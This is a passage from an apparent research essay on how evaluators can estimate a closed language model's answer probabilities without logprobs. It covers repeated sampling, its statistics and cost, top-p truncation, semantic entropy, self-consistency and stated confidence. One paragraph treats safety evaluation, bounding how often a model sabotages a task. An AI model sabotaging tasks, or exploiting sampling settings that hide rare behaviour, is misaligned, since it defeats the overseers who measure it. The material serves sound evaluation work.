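The 70/30 split is invented, but there is good evidence that reasoning makes final answers look more certain. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that written reasoning concentrated the model's token probabilities. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B on difficult arithmetic problems. The model got 81% of them right, and its answer tokens had a calibration error of 0.190, the full gap between 81% and 100%. It therefore gave its answer tokens a probability of almost 1 even when it was wrong, because once a chain of reasoning contains a mistake, the wrong number follows almost automatically.

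In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) measured how the probabilities of a model's final answers shift as it reasons. They stopped a chain of reasoning at several points, had the model finish it many times from each point, and counted the final answers. In one example, most continuations from early in the chain gave the answer 12, but most from later points gave 18. They tested 16 open-weight models on four sets of questions and found that models with similar accuracy could reach their answers in quite different ways.

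They also recorded how far into each chain one answer gained at least 80% of the probability and kept it. This point varied widely even for one model on one set of questions, with a standard deviation of about a third of the chain's length, though some of that variation presumably came from differences between the questions. An evaluator therefore can't pick a standard point in the chain to take a reading. The evaluator needs each answer's probability before the chain begins, which Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues had to estimate by sampling even though they had the models' weights. Calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible chain, which is infeasible because a single chain of 1,000 tokens with an average logprob of about −0.1 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and there are astronomically many others.

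OpenAI's guide implies that an evaluator can read GPT-6 Luna's logprobs by switching reasoning off. Those logprobs give a precise measure of how the model answers without reasoning, which may differ from how it answers after reasoning. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) explicitly separates the probability of an answer without thinking from its probability summed over reasoning chains. The two might be close for a simple choice, but the evaluator would have to sample answers with reasoning on to find out.

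Logprobs for the reasoning would be more useful than logprobs for the answer. Ma and colleagues found that averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower calibration error than using the answer tokens alone, in all 15 combinations of model and test. Logprobs for the reasoning could also reveal a preference directly if the chains of reasoning split at one recognizable word. For example, if the model began with "useful" 70% of the time and "fun" 30%, and the rest followed from that word, the logprobs from one run would show the split. This wouldn't work when the decision builds up gradually. Companies that hide the text of the reasoning are also unlikely to publish its probabilities.

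### Three things to measure

Whether logprobs are the right answer depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. One possible target is the output distribution, which is how often the model gives each answer to a fixed prompt with fixed settings. If the model replies immediately with a letter, the logprobs give this distribution almost exactly. If it reasons first, the probability of each answer is a sum over all the chains of reasoning the model could produce, so repeated runs are the best available measure even for someone with full access to the model.

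An evaluator may instead want to measure a preference that stays the same when the prompt is reworded or the options are reordered. Logprobs for one prompt can't show whether a preference is stable in this way, however accurate they are. In the original debugging example, the model chose debugging with probability 0.88 in one order and 0.40 in the other, and both numbers were correct for their order. The natural test is to estimate the preference from some wordings and orders, then check whether it predicts the model's choices in others.

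The most ambitious thing to measure is an internal state that drives the model's behavior. Output probabilities can miss information inside the model. Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier on models' internal activity as they judged answers, and compared it with the probability of "YES". When a reviewer could check only 5% of the answers, the classifier caught more of the errors than the probability did in all six combinations of model and test, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points.

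But the classifier needed thousands of answers marked right or wrong, and it did worse when applied to the other maths test, where some technical settings also differed. The researchers also couldn't tell whether it detected correctness or the model's belief about correctness. And a signal that predicts an answer may not have caused it. To show that an internal state causes a choice, researchers have to alter the state and see whether the choice changes, which requires access to the model's weights.

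The methods for closed models aim at the first two targets, and evaluators can check them in different ways:

| Method | Target | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Output distribution | Compare with logprobs on an open-weight model that answers without reasoning; for a reasoning model, compare with a much larger set of runs |
| Stated confidence | Output distribution | Compare with token probabilities or answer frequencies; on factual questions, also compare with the share of right answers |
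| Paired choices and rankings | Choice that survives rewording and reordering | Predict choices for pairs, orders and wordings left out of the estimate |
| Response time and answer length | Output distribution | See whether slower or longer answers go with more evenly split choices |
| Estimates from a second model | Output distribution | Compare with the first model's logprobs or answer frequencies |

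Researchers can't check any of these methods directly against an internal state while the model's weights are closed. The closest test is whether a measured preference predicts what the model does on real tasks.

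## How closely can repeated sampling recover the hidden probabilities?

The simplest substitute for logprobs is to run the same prompt many times and count the answers. The share of runs that give a particular answer, called its sampling frequency, gets closer to the model's probability for that answer as the number of runs grows. In the debugging example, 100 runs measure the choice probability to within about 8 percentage points. Measuring it to within 1 point takes several thousand runs, and some rare answers never appear.

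### Counting the answers

Suppose a model gives an answer with probability p, and k of n independent runs produce it. The estimate of p is k/n. It is right on average, and its typical error is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Since p is unknown, the evaluator uses k/n instead. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. With enough runs, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time.

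In the choice between debugging and a poem, the model picks debugging with probability 0.88 in one order and 0.40 in the other, which averages to 0.64. An evaluator who does 50 runs in each order, leaving out any that give neither letter, would expect debugging to win about 44 times and 20 times. The standard error of the average is:

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 50 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 50) / 2 = 0.042

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.56 to 0.72. Splitting the runs evenly lowers the standard error a little. It would be 0.048 if the evaluator chose the order at random for each run.

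Shrinking the interval to plus or minus 1 point would take about 6,600 runs. Finding out which task is ahead takes far fewer, since about 70 runs give an 80% chance that the interval excludes 0.5. But if the model had no position bias and picked debugging with probability 0.52, reaching that 80% chance would take about 4,900 runs.

The formula for the standard error fails when the counts are small or lopsided. If all ten runs pick debugging, it gives a standard error of zero. The Clopper-Pearson (exact) interval avoids this by using the probability of each possible count. Its lower end is the value of p at which k or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the value at which k or fewer would. For ten out of ten, it runs from 0.69 to 1. For 44 out of 50, it runs from 0.76 to 0.95, while the simpler formula gives 0.79 to 0.97.

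Sometimes an evaluator needs only one end of an interval. Braun, Grebe and colleagues altered the images in homework questions so that AI models would pick a particular wrong answer (*Fighting Fire with Fire*, 2026). They queried Claude, Gemini and GPT models repeatedly to estimate how often this worked, then used cautious lower bounds on those probabilities to build a test for copied homework. With 20 questions, the test catches at least 95% of students who copy every answer and wrongly flags fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest ones, given the researchers' assumptions about how honest students answer.

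### Near-certain choices and rare behaviour

An error of one percentage point matters little when the probability is near 0.5 but a great deal when it is near 1. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), reflect this difference better than the probability does. In a choice between two letters, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits. When estimated from n samples, they have a standard error of roughly 1 / √(n p(1 − p)).

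| True probability | Log-odds | Standard error after 100 runs, in points | Runs for a standard error of 0.2 in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 0.88 | 2.0 | 3.2 | about 240 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1.0 | about 2,500 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.3 | about 25,000 |

If a model chooses an option with probability 0.999, about nine out of ten sets of 100 runs will contain only that option, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. A common fix is to add half a run to each option's count, which turns 100 out of 100 into 0.995. A set of 100 identical answers gives this same estimate whether the true probability is 0.999 or 0.999999, so the estimate depends more on the fix than on the model's true probability.

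The log-odds are usable for debugging and the poem, whose probabilities are less extreme. Averaging them over the two orders gives the 0.8 lead that comes from the content of the options. With 50 runs in each order, that lead has a standard error of about 0.26 and a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 1.3, which corresponds to probabilities of 0.57 to 0.79.

Safety evaluators often want to show that a model almost never does something, such as sabotage a task. If the behaviour has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs with no cases. One case raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator then needs about 4,700 runs in total. Even at a rate below 1 in 1,000, the behaviour could still occur up to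 1,000 times a day in a service that handles a million similar requests daily.

The probabilities of rare answers are also hard to estimate when there are many options. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) considered how to obtain a model's probabilities for about 300 destination airports, and concluded that asking for one destination at a time would take thousands of calls to estimate the unlikely ones. When the researchers tried this with Llama-3.3-70B for flights from Indianapolis, the answers were concentrated on very few airports at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1. They treat this as a weakness of the method. But if the model nearly always names the same few airports, the counts describe its output correctly, even though they are a poor guide to its estimate of where travellers go.

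### What the runs cost

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Customers pay for the model's reasoning even when they can't see it, as Classmethod's *I tried out Claude Fable 5* noted of an earlier model in the series. A run with a 150-token prompt and 300 output tokens, nearly all of them hidden reasoning, therefore costs 1.32 cents. With 2,000 output tokens, the same prompt costs 8.12 cents per run.

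| Goal | Runs | Cost at 300 output tokens | Cost at 2,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, to within about 8 points | 100 | $1.32 | $8.12 |
| Rule out a behaviour above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $40 | $244 |
| One pair, to within 1 point | 6,600 | $87 | $536 |
| 1,000 pairs, 100 runs each | 100,000 | $1,320 | $8,120 |

Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token. For one pair, these sums are small for a company and for most research groups, but they grow quickly when an evaluator compares hundreds of outcomes, several wordings and a few models.

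A model that answered without reasoning first and returned logprobs would be far cheaper to measure. At Fable 5.2's rates, 1,000 pairs would cost $2.80, assuming two queries per pair and about five output tokens per query. The saving comes partly from skipping the reasoning and partly from needing fewer runs.

### Why logprobs need fewer runs

Logprobs save runs because they remove the randomness of drawing an answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this matters for a test with many questions. The average score varies for two reasons: some questions are harder than others, and the model's answer to any one question varies from run to run. If x is the model's average score on a question and σ² is the variance between runs of that question, then for n questions with K runs each:

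Var(average score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

In Miller's example, the model's chance of getting a question right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between repeated answers to the same question is 1/6. Running each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of reruns can cut it by more than two-thirds. With logprobs, the evaluator can read the probability of the right answer directly and get the full two-thirds reduction from one query per question. On a test of 1,000 questions, this reduction lowers the standard error from 1.6 percentage points to 0.9.

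Evaluators who can't see logprobs can reduce error more by adding questions than by repeating them. Asking 3,000 questions once each also gives an error of 0.9 points, while asking 1,000 questions three times each gives 1.2.

The same holds for the wording of a preference question. Suppose a model chooses debugging with an average probability of 0.64 across all reasonable wordings, and the probability typically differs by 0.15 from one wording to another. An evaluator who runs one wording 100 times would estimate that average with a standard error of about 0.16, nearly all of it due to the choice of wording. The standard error falls to about 0.07 with ten wordings run ten times each, and to about 0.05 with 100 wordings run once each. Treating the 100 runs of ten wordings as independent would understate the standard error. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard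 error on one reading test.

The benefit of using logprobs is less certain when the model reasons before answering, and Miller recommends using them only for tests without written reasoning. In *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much an evaluator gains by reading the answer probabilities at the end of each chain of reasoning instead of counting answers. Their goal was to identify the model's most common answer with a set level of confidence.

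If the top two answers are close, the number of runs needed when counting answers grows with 1/gap², where the gap is the difference between their probabilities. Reading the answer probabilities at the end of each chain reduces this to roughly 1/gap if every chain ends with the same split between the answers, but doesn't help if each chain ends with all the probability on one answer.

In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, reading the probabilities took 46% to 96% fewer runs than counting answers. But they had flattened the answer probabilities by dividing the logits by between 4 and 32, which made the model seem much less committed to an answer at the end of each chain than it was. Without flattening, and with a limit of 128 runs, reading the probabilities confirmed Qwen3-1.7B's most common answer at 95% confidence in 90.8% of trials, compared with 89.3% for the better of two counting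 methods. The gap was larger for Llama-3.2-1B, at 56.6% against 37.5%. The strongest current models usually finish their reasoning committed to an answer, so their results would probably be closer to Qwen3-1.7B's.

### Tests against real logprobs

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) compared sampling with logprobs on OLMo-7B, an open model that answers directly. The paper prompted the model with the first 16 tokens of passages from the model's training data and estimated the probability of the true next token by counting how often it was sampled. Across 3 million passages, the estimates correlated with the real probabilities at 0.71 with one sample per passage, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. A single sample can only give an estimate of 0 or 1, so the 0.71 correlation shows that crude estimates can be informative across millions of prompts, not that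 any one of them is accurate.

Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, tested whether frequencies can flag wrong answers as well as logits can. They asked six small models multiple-choice questions 20 times each at a temperature of 1, then calculated how spread out the answers were, using first the frequencies and then the logits. The average AUROC on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, was 0.673 for frequencies and 0.661 for logits. On three other tests, the two differed by less than 0.01, and logits scored higher on one of them.

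Yang and Liu conclude that frequencies can replace logits for this purpose. That seems right, with two reservations. First, they counted a model as correct if its most frequent sampled answer was correct, so the same random variation in sampling affected both the frequencies and the correctness they were meant to predict, which could slightly favour frequencies. Second, AUROC depends only on ranking, so the test doesn't show that a frequency of 0.8 matches a probability of 0.8.

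In *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (Pauk and Pacheco, 2025), sampling did worse than token probabilities when a model labeled the moral values in tweets by members of the US Congress. Scores from sampled answers gave an F1 of 0.389, where 1 means no missed or wrong labels. The probabilities of multiple-choice letters gave 0.457, and the probability of "True" for each label gave 0.498. On a second task, identifying the roles that people and things played in the tweets, sampling beat the multiple-choice letters by 0.387 to 0.348. The methods used different prompts, so some of these differences come from the prompts rather than from access to probabilities.

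### What locked settings do to the counts

A fixed temperature of 1 is good for estimating probabilities because it leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. In his example, the chance of a right answer varies evenly across questions from 0 to 1. A temperature of zero makes the model always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest, which removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. When the chances run from 1/3 to 1, the average score also rises from 67% to 75%.

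Top-p does more damage because it removes answers completely. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, lets developers omit top-p or set it to at least 0.99 but below 1. Its successor page, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, lets them omit it or set it to exactly 0.99. Anthropic tells developers to omit top-p on both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. These rules don't specify what value the model uses when top-p is omitted. For older Claude models, AWS's *Request and Response* lists a default of 0.999.

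Even a top-p of 0.999 can exclude the behaviour an evaluator is looking for. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.9992 and "B" a probability of 0.0008. "A" alone exceeds the 0.999 threshold, so the sampler drops "B" and the model answers "A" every time. After a million runs, the evaluator could conclude that "B" has a probability below 3 in a million, when the model assigns it 800 in a million. At a top-p of 0.99, the sampler drops every other answer whenever one token has a probability of 0.99 or more.

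The cut applies to each token separately, so it doesn't remove every rare behaviour. A model might reach an unusual decision through a long series of ordinary words, each likely enough to survive. But some chains of reasoning can only start with a very unlikely word, and the cut removes these even if the rest would follow easily. Without the logprobs, an evaluator can't calculate how much these effects change the final answers.

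Customers who use the service with the same locked settings will never see the dropped answers either, so the counts describe the product correctly. They describe the underlying model less well, which matters if the company later changes the settings or offers the model elsewhere.

### Answers in the model's own words

Counting answers is easy when each one is a single letter. If the evaluator instead asks "What would you like to work on?", ten runs might produce ten different sentences, and the evaluator has to group them by meaning before counting them.

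The best-known method for this is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses a language model to check whether each of two answers implies the other, puts them in the same group if so, and measures how spread out the groups are. The original version weighted the groups by the probabilities of the answers. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that needs only counts, which suits closed models:

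H = −Σ (nᵢ / n) ln(nᵢ / n)

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in group i. If the model chooses debugging in six of ten answers, a poem in three and an essay in one, H is 0.90. H would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if each meant something different.

With few runs, this number is usually too low, because some meanings haven't appeared yet. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. The method relies on the number of groups that contain only one answer. If one answer in ten is the only one with its meaning, about a tenth of the model's probability probably lies on meanings that haven't appeared. For the three groups in the example, the estimate is then about 3.3 meanings in all (3 × 10 / 9).

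McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with another based on how similar the answers are, and used the result to correct the entropy. They tested five open models on four sets of questions and used 100 answers, weighted by their real probabilities, as the reference. With ten answers, the corrected entropy was closer to the reference than the plain count for all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Gemma-3 on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.79 to 0.69. The estimated number of meanings alone flagged wrong answers about as well as far more complicated methods, including Kernel Language Entropy (2024) and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (2025), which measure degrees of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into strict groups.

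Strict grouping, which requires two replies to imply each other, can separate replies that express the same preference. "I'd debug code because it's useful" implies "I'd debug code", but the reverse isn't true, so a literal reading of the rule puts them in separate groups. It is simpler to choose the categories beforehand and have a person or a second model record which task each reply picks. The evaluator can then use the same standard errors as before, although they don't account for labelling mistakes.

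### Agreement between runs as a sign of correctness

Repeated runs can also indicate how far to trust an answer. A technique called self-consistency runs a question several times and takes the most common answer. The share of runs that give that answer serves as a confidence score. The idea is that a model's answers will vary from run to run if it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly.

Agreement between runs is a poor guide to correctness when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reviews several examples. Tan and colleagues (2025) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between runs, but only 0.46, worse than guessing, for errors that recurred in every run. Ding (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on a set of hard science questions when more than 80%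 of its runs agreed. Shuffling the answer options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from position bias.

In a September 2026 study, Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes repeated mistakes more common. The study used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode, on three sets of maths problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in many other ways. Another researcher, Bahuguna, had tried to switch reasoning on and off in a hosted model, but the provider accepted the setting and ignored it.

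The main measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical. For example, if four of six wrong answers are 18 and the other two are 12, the chance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. Switching reasoning on raised this chance in all ten combinations of model and test, by a median of 0.13. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on one set of maths problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on the hard science questions.

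Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so they got different questions wrong in the two modes. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that a model got wrong at least twice in both modes. One combination had too few such questions, but the increase appeared in all nine others. Both modes used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which make runs more alike than they would be at a temperature of 1. These settings can't explain the difference between the modes, but they may have affected its size.

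Agreement remained a good sign of correctness. On the first set of maths problems, its AUROC for the 8B model was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without. On the other four tests combined, it was 0.805 and 0.869. The 32B model showed the same pattern. The drop with reasoning was modest and didn't appear on every test. Reasoning also cut the share of questions on which most of a model's answers were wrong, from 37% to 14%. A user who takes the majority answer is therefore better off with reasoning on, but should be less reassured when every run agrees.

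On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses limit how well any confidence score can perform. Gemma-3-12B got about 39% of the hard science questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, just over half of its right answers were lucky, and nothing in its output could distinguish those from unlucky guesses. Althoubi calculates that the highest possible AUROC in this case is 0.735, which makes the observed 0.605 for agreement look less poor.

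Access to logprobs would not have fixed the repeated mistakes. Althoubi gave more weight to runs with higher confidence scores, some based on answer logprobs, in 280 combinations of method, model and test. None did significantly better than a simple majority vote. The spread of the eight answers was also a more consistent measure than the spread of probabilities at the answer token. Its average AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model, while the token measure's AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across tests of a single model.

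Althoubi studied only questions with right answers, so it is unclear whether reasoning also makes preferences more uniform. If it does, a model might choose debugging in 95 of 100 runs with reasoning and 70 without. Both counts could be accurate, so an evaluator would need to report the reasoning setting with the result.

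## Does a model's stated confidence match its token probabilities?

An evaluator can ask the model how sure it is instead of running a prompt a hundred times. This takes a single reply and works on any chatbot. The number or phrase the model gives is its stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalized confidence.

A model's stated confidence can match the probability it gives its answer, or it can match how often such answers are right. Suppose a model gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.99, says it is 80% sure, and is right on 80% of similar questions. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated but is 19 points below the token probability. If it said "99%", it would report the token probability correctly but be overconfident. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a model is reporting its token probabilities. When a model chooses between debugging code and writing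 a poem, there is no right answer, so an evaluator can only ask whether the stated confidence matches the token probability.

### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for a number along with the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* used a prompt by Tian and colleagues (2023) that asks for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is correct.

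Other prompts describe the levels of the scale in words. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) has models rate future events from 1, "extremely unlikely", to 10, "extremely likely". *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) divides a scale of 0 to 100 into eight bands. The top band is for answers that are trivially obvious, and the bottom one comes with an instruction to consider switching the answer.

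An evaluator can also use a separate prompt to ask a model how certain it is about an answer it has already given. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) showed a model the question, the options and its answer, but attributed the answer to "a language model" because models tend to favor their own work. The model then chose one of six levels from "very certain" to "very uncertain".

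The most detailed method is to ask the model for a probability for every option. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions about images. They did not require the probabilities to add up to 100%, so a model could rate two options as likely or all of them as unlikely. When a model left out a probability, they recorded 50%, which would make a model that often leaves them out look hesitant.

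For the choice between debugging and a poem, the four methods might look like this:

| Method | Question | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | Which task would you rather do, and how sure are you, from 0 to 100? | Debugging, 85 |
| Described levels | Which task would you rather do, and is the preference slight, moderate or strong? | Debugging, moderate |
| Separate query | A language model chose debugging over a poem. How certain is that choice? | Fairly certain |
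| Probability for each option | In 100 separate conversations, how often would you choose each task? | Debugging 70, poem 30 |

Only the last question asks for the quantity that token probabilities measure. A reply of "Debugging, 85" could mean that the model would pick debugging in 85 runs out of 100, or that it would pick debugging every time and 85 is how strongly it prefers debugging.

### Comparisons with token probabilities

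In one of the early direct comparisons, Kumar and colleagues gave six models multiple-choice questions from five sets covering common sense, science and riddles. For each answer, they took the probability of the chosen letter, rescaled so that the probabilities of the options added up to 1. They converted the model's stated certainty, which had six levels, into a score from 0 to 1. They compared the two measures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the answers in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

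The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.47 for GPT-4, depending on the question set. It was 0.25 to 0.40 for a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, and about zero for an early version. For two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-2, it ranged from −0.14 to 0.15.

Some of the disagreements between token probability and stated certainty are reasonable. One question asked where "you" met your best friend since kindergarten. The model answered "school" with a token probability of 0.99 but a stated certainty of only 0.20. "School" is clearly the best option, which explains the high token probability, but nobody can know where an unnamed person met a friend. In the opposite direction, when asked where one would worry about finding a cavity, a model gave "teeth" a token probability of 0.69 but said it was very certain.

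*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two GPT-3.5 models on factual questions with short answers. The researchers told each model to add "certain" or "uncertain" after its answer, and compared that word with the average logprob of the answer's tokens. The rank correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 across eight combinations of model and question set.

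They then sorted the answers by token probability, divided them into ten equal groups and compared the group averages. The correlation rose to between 0.75 and 0.95 in six of the eight combinations, but reached only 0.48 and 0.12 in the other two. A single reply is either "certain" or "uncertain", so it can't reflect small differences in probability, but the share of "certain" replies in a group can. This kind of stated confidence can therefore show that a model is surer about one large set of questions than another, but it reveals little about any single answer.

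A free-text answer also has no single token probability to compare with its stated confidence, because the probability depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average probability per token was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Much of the difference came from whether the prompt asked for a short answer, probably because models otherwise give some of the probability to full-sentence answers.

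Changing the prompt also changed which measure looked better at picking out right answers. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, while token probabilities scored 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, which measure did better changed by more than chance could explain. This may account for part of the disagreement between earlier studies. Ni and colleagues concluded that token probabilities were more accurate than stated confidence, but they had measured the probabilities after a prompt that also asked for confidence, the kind of prompt after which token probabilities do best.

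When the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, changing the prompt moved the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average and never changed which measure scored higher. Kumar and colleagues also used letters, so their results are probably less sensitive to the choice of prompt. For the same reason, forced choices are well suited to comparing stated confidence with logprobs on a model that still reveals them. Evaluators should use the same prompt for both, because removing the request for confidence when reading the logprobs changes the conditions under which the model answers.

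### Stated confidence and accuracy

Early chatbots were badly overconfident. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that most stated confidences were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, and suggested that models might be imitating how people talk about confidence. The average calibration error for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the open model Vicuna exceeded 0.377. In the tests by Ni and colleagues, the chat version of GPT-3.5 labelled 79% of its answers certain and got 42% right.

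Giving nearly every answer the same round number also lowers AUROC, and some recent models still do it. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, to answer a set of hard questions and rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The model gave 100 more than 98% of the time. Its ratings on the same questions varied more when the scale had ten levels, each with a description.

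Stated confidence can also miss the difference between a right answer and a plausible wrong one. In another test, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* supplied the answer and had the model write only the probability. On average, models gave the right answer a probability 5.6 points higher than a wrong answer produced by another model. They gave both answers the same probability in 46% of pairs, and gave the wrong answer a higher one in 22%. Changing a correct answer from an accepted alternative spelling to the standard one had a larger effect, raising confidence by 11.4 points.

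Hsiao's September 2026 study is more favorable. It tested up to 18 models as judges of other texts. In one set of nine tasks, with 300 examples each, ten models decided whether a source document supported a claim. Each model answered "True" or "False" and gave its confidence on the scale with eight described bands.

Hsiao then added two things to the prompt. One was a warning that began "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and told the model to look for reasons it might be wrong. The other was a short debate, in which the model had to argue for "True", then argue for "False", and only then decide. The full prompt reduced the calibration error of all ten models, including these eight:

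| Model | Calibration error with the described scale | With the warning and debate added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% |

The warning accounted for nearly all of this effect. The debate on its own barely changed calibration, though it led models to use more of the scale. The full prompt also lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points for the five older models and raised it by 0.7 for the five newer ones.

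Newer models were not better calibrated. With the described scale alone, the average error was about 11% for both the older and the newer five. With the full prompt, it was 6.7% for the older models and 7.9% for the newer ones. The newer models were better at following the longer prompt without losing accuracy.

Hsiao could compare stated confidence directly with logprobs only on four GPT models, because Claude has never returned logprobs and newer Gemini models no longer do. The models judged news summaries that experts had already rated. In G-Eval, the logprob method, the model gives a rating, and the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, the score is 4.4.

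From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, scores based on stated confidence agreed more and more with the experts, while G-Eval's agreement went up and down. Hsiao also measured how much the agreement fell on qualities that the experts themselves disputed, such as a summary's relevance. It fell less for G-Eval with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and less for stated confidence with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

This is good evidence for using stated confidence when a recent GPT model judges text, but it covers only one company's models and one kind of task. The methods also differed in more than their use of logprobs, since G-Eval asked for a rating while the others asked for a verdict and a confidence. OpenAI's API also returned up to 20 logprobs per position for the two older models but only 5 for the two newer ones, which could have made G-Eval's averages less exact. The trend across models appeared even without the warning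 and the debate, so the extra reasoning can't fully explain it.

Yuan and colleagues tested small open models on forecasting and found that neither stated confidence nor token probabilities were clearly better. They compared both measures with the aggregated predictions of human forecasters on the website Metaculus, before and after giving each model a relevant news item. Both were poorly calibrated against the human forecasts. Dang and colleagues propose combining the two measures and report that this improved calibration and error detection, but their method can't be used when token probabilities are hidden.

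### Confidence as a sign of commitment

In a June 2026 study, Kumaran suggests that a model's stated confidence mostly expresses something other than its chance of being right. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". If stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, it should predict correctness about as well as it predicts that decision.

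Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average over 46 comparisons. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero. Among the four models that did not reason first, token probabilities also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

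The difference of 0.16 could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If the model withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 60%, for example, confidence would predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict and examined the rest. If the rest were only noise, it should have predicted nothing. In the models that did not reason first, the rest had a median AUROC of 0.64 for the decision to show the answer and 0.49, no better than guessing, for correctness.

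This is persuasive as long as token probabilities capture most of the information the model has about its answer, which is more plausible for a one-letter answer than for one that follows long reasoning. Among the models that reasoned first, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make. That fits the earlier finding that a reasoning model's final answer token has a probability near 1 whether or not the answer is right. For such models, stated confidence may be more useful than logprobs even when both are available.

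A measure of commitment might even be useful for evaluating preferences. If a model says it is 90% sure it would rather debug code, and this means it would keep that choice when asked again, the number is some evidence of how strong the preference is. However, Kumaran tested only questions with right answers, so we don't yet know whether confidence in a preference works the same way.

### Stating a whole distribution

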